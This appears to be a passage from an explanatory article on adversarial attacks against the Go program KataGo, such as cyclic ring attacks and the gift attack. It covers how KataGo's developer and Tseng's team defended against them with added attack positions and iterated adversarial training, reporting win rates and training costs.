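In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting some self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. He wrote the positions by hand, using the adversary's strategy as a model. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* puts their share at 0.08 per cent of games, or one in 1,250. Players on Go servers then found other forms of ring that KataGo misjudged. The developer added those as well, and the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent. (He was already quoting the higher figure after about two months, so if both numbers are right, the share rose quickly.)

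KataGo already used outside positions on a much larger scale. In 2023, about 14 per cent of its self-play games started from custom positions that ordinary self-play rarely reaches, including some from the flying dagger joseki. Tseng's team trained their vision transformer without these positions, and it lost a game to a professional who played the flying dagger and got well ahead early. A single game is weak evidence that the positions help, but early KataGo versions had the same weakness before the developer added positions from that joseki.

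### What the added positions change

Noise and forked games change single moves, and an archive such as Go-Exploit's holds only positions that self-play or its searches have reached, so none of these methods is likely to produce an endangered ring. Self-play would need a long series of strange moves, made by chance, to reach one. A game that starts from an attack position has the ring on the board from the beginning and, unlike a side position, is played to a real result.

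However, the same network still plays both sides, so a mistake both sides make can go unpunished. This probably explains why KataGo improved first in positions close to the final capture. In RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, the developer reported that the newest network had improved a lot, but mostly in those positions. He expected the learning to "propagate backward" over later networks.

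1. A game starts a few moves before the capture. The search finds the capture even though the network's first estimate is wrong, and the result records the loss of the ring.
2. Training on such results corrects the network's estimate for positions near the capture.
3. In a game that starts ten moves earlier, the search now reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly. One player attacks the ring or the other defends it in time, and the result is informative there too.

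Zahavy and colleagues got a similar benefit in chess when they started games from later positions in a puzzle's solution.

The developer, writing as lightvector, had called the change a very early experiment to see whether a tiny share of positions would force the network to learn about rings. After two months, he reported in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* that the policy and value predictions had shifted dramatically in many of the positions. Each new network was still improving, though some kinds of ring seemed harder to learn. He thought the rapid change supported his estimate that endangered rings had made up much less than a few tenths of a per cent of ordinary self-play.

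The number of added games was small but not negligible. By the May 2023 network, KataGo had generated about 266 million training samples since the last network without attack positions, or some 5.3 million games at the run's average of about 51 samples per game. If between 0.08 and 0.3 per cent of those games started from attack positions, there were about 4,200 to 16,000 of them. The same calculation gives 20,000 to 75,000 for the May 2024 network.

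### New ring attacks on the trained networks

The added positions worked against the adversary they came from. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack team's website, reports that the May 2023 network beat the original adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1 per cent) without search. The 2022 network had lost every game under that condition, so the network itself must have learned to handle these rings better. Tseng and colleagues report that with search, the defended network never lost to the original adversary.

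But an attacker can train again too. The team continued training the cyclic adversary against three of the newer KataGo networks.

| KataGo network | Adversary | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins in a longer search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the change | Original | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023 | Original, trained further | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | "Continuous" | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
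| May 2024 | "Big" | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

The table shows that each network still had a weakness to rings that an adversary could find, and that a long search did not remove it. The win rates are not evidence that KataGo became easier to beat after May 2023, because the adversaries had different amounts and kinds of training, and the 17.5 per cent is only 7 wins in 40 games.

All three new adversaries changed the details of the attack. The 2023 adversary moved the ring from a corner to the middle of one side. The continuous adversary builds nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, with stones that cut each other in two places. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had narrowed the range of attacks that still worked, so the adversary had to be more exact. The big adversary makes a larger, oblong ring and leaves it open towards the centre for a long time.

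In February 2024, after the team had disclosed the continuous attack, the developer added positions from the attack's games to training. The May 2024 network lost 3 per cent of games to the continuous adversary at 4,096 visits, down from 65 per cent for the December network. This improvement came faster than the first, which had taken several hundred million training steps.

The big adversary beat that newer network after a further 293 GPU-days of training, equivalent to 0.7 per cent of the computation used to train the network. It was still improving when the team stopped training it. It needed so little further training partly because it started from the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network. Including all earlier training, the adversary took 3,671 GPU-days, or 9 per cent of the newer network's total.

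The big adversary also won 35 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the continuous adversary, which had trained against that network. So the weakness to large rings existed before the February repair, which did not fix it.

Kellin Pelrine tried both attacks by hand against the December network. The big attack worked on his third attempt, with KataGo using 4,096 visits. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the team's website, reports that he failed more than 20 times with the continuous attack at 512 visits before he won. In the winning game, his last threat against the ring was also a valuable capture elsewhere. The obvious value of the capture may have made the search less likely to examine the move's effect on the ring.

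### The gift attack

For another attack on the December 2023 network, the team started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet discovered rings, hoping this would encourage it to explore. It found a weakness unrelated to rings and won 91 per cent of games against the network at 512 visits, although the network is already superhuman at 64.

The attack exploits a sequence that Go players call sending two, returning one.

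1. The victim has a stone next to one of the adversary's groups and adds a second stone beside it, for no good reason. The adversary can now capture both.
2. The adversary captures the two stones with a single stone.
3. Normally the victim would recapture that stone, which would leave the board exactly as it was before step 1.
4. The rules of these matches forbid recreating any earlier arrangement of stones, so the recapture is illegal. The adversary uses the extra time to make a second eye, and a group that was dead comes back to life.

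One of these games is the earlier example in which the victim's estimated chance of winning had reached 98 per cent by move 24. The victim first offered two stones at move 206, when the gift was still harmless. At move 263 the adversary formed an eye at the top of the board, which meant that another gift there would save its whole group. The victim made that gift at move 344. A second group came back to life on the left after move 366, and the adversary won by 10.5 points.

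Half of KataGo's 2019 training games used the looser repetition rule, which would have allowed the recapture in step 3 because the recapture leaves the other player to move. Training under both rules may have contributed to the error, but it can't fully explain it. The network's input includes the rules and marks the moves that the repetition rule forbids. Tseng and colleagues also point out that the gift gains nothing even if the recapture is legal.

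Deeper search largely stops the gift attack. The adversary's win rate drops sharply above 1,024 visits, probably because the damage always comes a few moves after the gift, so a longer search finds it. In the cyclic attack, by contrast, the decisive mistake can come much earlier than the capture. Pelrine won with the gift attack when KataGo used a single visit, but his attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. He suggests that the attack works only if the victim rates the gift highly enough to play it but doesn't search the area long enough to see what happens next. Those conditions are harder to arrange when KataGo searches more.

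The gift adversary won no games against the 2022 network, even at four visits. This was probably because it had specialized in steering one particular opponent, not because newer training had created the weakness, since the developer found that older networks also misjudged the positions from its games. He also added these positions to training in February 2024. Against the May 2024 network, the adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits.

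### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Writing positions by hand requires someone to notice an attack and know enough Go to describe it. Tseng's team also tried a method that doesn't require either. They fine-tuned the 2022 network against the original cyclic adversary, then trained the adversary further to beat the fine-tuned network, and repeated this for nine rounds.

In each round, the victim played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. That is 225 times KataGo's initial share of 0.08 per cent, and 60 times a share of 0.3 per cent. The team recorded only the victim's moves in games against the adversary, so these games supplied about 10 per cent of the data. The team chose this mix after preliminary tests. The victim often became much weaker at ordinary Go when these games supplied at least 20 per cent of the data, and it learned the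 defence more slowly when they supplied 5 per cent or less.

To keep the experiment simple, the team also switched off random komi, handicaps, forked games and openings from the policy prior. The experiment therefore didn't test whether these features would have helped the victim apply what it learned to other attacks.

Over the nine rounds, training the victim to defend took 282 GPU-days, and training the adversary to attack took 5,114, about 18 times as many. In every round, the victim, using 256 visits per move, soon won more than 95 per cent of games against the adversary it was training on. But it rarely reached 100 per cent, and it still lost many games when it used very little search. The final victim could also beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds, probably because their games were still in its training data.

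The team then tested the final victim against three adversaries it had not trained on. One was the ninth-round adversary, which had learned to beat this victim. The other two had no access to the victims from earlier rounds, so they were more like outside attackers.

| Adversary | Where its training began | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Atari" | Early version, before it used rings | 81% | 4% | not given |
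| "Stalling" | Original cyclic adversary | 91% | 5% | not given |
| Ninth round | Adversary from the eighth round | not given | 59% | 42% |

The atari adversary is named after the Go term for a stone or group that the opponent can capture on the next move. It leaves many of its own stones in atari. It also leads the victim to build a ring out of bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap. These connections are usually strong, because if one player enters the gap, the other can connect through the remaining space. *Iterated adversarial training*, the team's page on this experiment, follows one such game. The ring is visible by move 102, and the adversary takes more than 100 moves to enclose it. From move 217, the adversary threatens to split the joints. The victim connects them, which uses up the ring's own liberties, and it loses the entire group after a last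 mistake at move 222. The victim could have saved the group by capturing any of the stones the adversary had left in atari.

The stalling adversary passes for its first few moves and then plays a fairly conventional cyclic attack. The purpose of the passes is unclear. The team suggests they may lead to positions unlike those in the victim's training, or may just suit the adversary's style. If KataGo were allowed to answer a pass by ending the game, it would defeat the adversary when the adversary plays Black, but the team expects that training under that setting would have produced another cyclic attack instead.

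The final victim can be beaten even when it searches for a long time. The ninth-round adversary won 42 per cent of games against it at 65,536 visits, although that adversary had trained only against searches of up to 512. The other two adversaries' low win rates at 4,096 visits therefore reflect what they had learned, not a lack of errors to exploit. Training can also stall. The atari adversary stopped improving after 1,401 GPU-days, while the original one made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found the attack that worked against deep search.

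*Beyond the Board*, an article about the same experiments, says that new attacks on the defended programs were harder to find than attacks on the undefended KataGo. This is true for deep search, but with 256 visits the atari adversary was winning more than 60 per cent of games after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit the undefended network. The extra training also made the victim slightly weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits it was about 107 Elo below the network it started from, though still superhuman.

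### Too few examples or too little generalization

These failures may have occurred because KataGo saw too few rings, and the ones it saw were too alike, in which case a longer and more varied list of positions would solve the problem. Or the network may learn each form of the attack almost separately, so that any list would leave out similar positions that it still gets wrong. An early commenter in the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS* said that image classifiers can learn to resist one pattern of noise and still fail on a slightly different one. But the commenter added that the attacks on KataGo fell into clear categories, so perhaps the network could learn them one by one, with search handling the positions it still missed.

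The answer depends on how many kinds of ring the network learns from each training example. Suppose, for illustration, that rings differ in five features, such as their size, their location and the shape of the group inside, and that each feature has four versions, which makes 4⁵ = 1,024 kinds of ring. From each example, the network might learn only that kind, or also the kinds that differ from it in one or two features. The table gives the expected number of kinds that remain unlearned if the examples are picked at random.

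| What each example teaches | Unlearned after 50 examples | Unlearned after 500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Its own kind only | 975 | 628 |
| Also kinds that differ in one feature | 466 | 0.4 |
| Also kinds that differ in up to two features | 4 | almost none |

Making the list of attack positions ten times as long closes nearly every gap if the network generalizes even moderately well, but leaves most of them open if it doesn't generalize at all, and an adversary needs only one gap.

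Several results suggest that the network generalizes to some extent. During the first four rounds of the iterated experiment, the victims got steadily better at beating the continuous adversary, which they had never played and which had trained against a different program. That adversary won only 5 per cent of games against the final victim, but the five rounds of training after the fourth added little protection against it.

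The ninth-round adversary gives the opposite result. It had never trained against KataGo's December 2023 network, yet it won 66 per cent of games against it at 256 visits and 36 per cent at 4,096. After a year of training on hand-written positions, the network was still vulnerable to this adversary's rings, which enclose a small diamond of four stones. Tseng and colleagues write that a person who knows how to beat one cyclic attack would almost certainly know how to beat them all, usually by capturing the group inside the ring before the ring runs out of liberties.

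Too little training on attacks is unlikely to be the whole problem. The iterated victims played 18 per cent of their games against an attacker, dozens of times KataGo's share of attack positions even after that share had grown, and they were still vulnerable. A lack of variety is harder to rule out. All nine adversaries descended from the same one, each starting where the last had stopped, and once an adversary has found an attack that wins, training does little to push it toward others. The size, location and inner shape of the rings changed from round to round, but the victims never faced a broad sample of rings at once.

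The gift attack exploits a different kind of gap, one that no list of rings would have covered. The developer could fix it only after an adversary had found it, which supports the view that a list will always miss something. But the same adversary stopped winning after the fix, which fits the commenter's hope that KataGo could learn the categories one at a time, although nobody knows how many remain.

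Search made up for the gaps in training against the gift, atari and stalling attacks. It lowered the win rates of the big and ninth-round adversaries, but at 65,536 visits they still won 56 and 42 per cent of games, respectively.

Together, the results suggest that weak generalization is the main problem, since programs remained vulnerable to similar forms of the attack even after training on a large number of games or after several successive repairs. They don't show that training on a finite list of attacks must fail. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, and that the main obstacle is the effort of finding them. A direct test, which no published experiment has run, would keep the number of attack games fixed and vary how many kinds of ring they contain. It would hold some kinds back from training, as Zahavy and colleagues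 did with the Penrose positions, and then train a new adversary against each program.

### Networks from 2025 and 2026

The newest KataGo network in these tests is from May 2024. There appears to be no published test of a KataGo network from 2025 or 2026 against the old adversaries or newly trained ones.

The networks have changed a lot since then. According to KataGo's training site, the main run began using a large convolutional network from outside contributors for self-play in April 2026. The run added its first transformers in late August. By mid-September, training with them looked fast and healthy, though the developers believed training problems were still limiting the transformers' strength.

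These networks are the strongest the project has produced, but its ratings are weak evidence of how well they resist attacks. The ratings come from games between KataGo networks, mostly with several hundred visits per move, and such games rarely contain an endangered ring. Tseng and colleagues also found that their own transformer became more vulnerable to the original adversary as it grew stronger during training. That result may not hold for the new transformers, because Tseng and colleagues' project was much smaller and used no attack positions in training.

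If KataGo still uses attack positions at the rates reported in 2022 and 2023, a few hundred to about a thousand of its roughly 400,000 games a week now start from them. The new networks may have learned much more about rings from these games than the 2024 network had. To find out, someone would have to train new adversaries against the new networks, which also takes engineering work. Tseng's team left out a larger KataGo network from May 2024 because their attack software did not yet support it.
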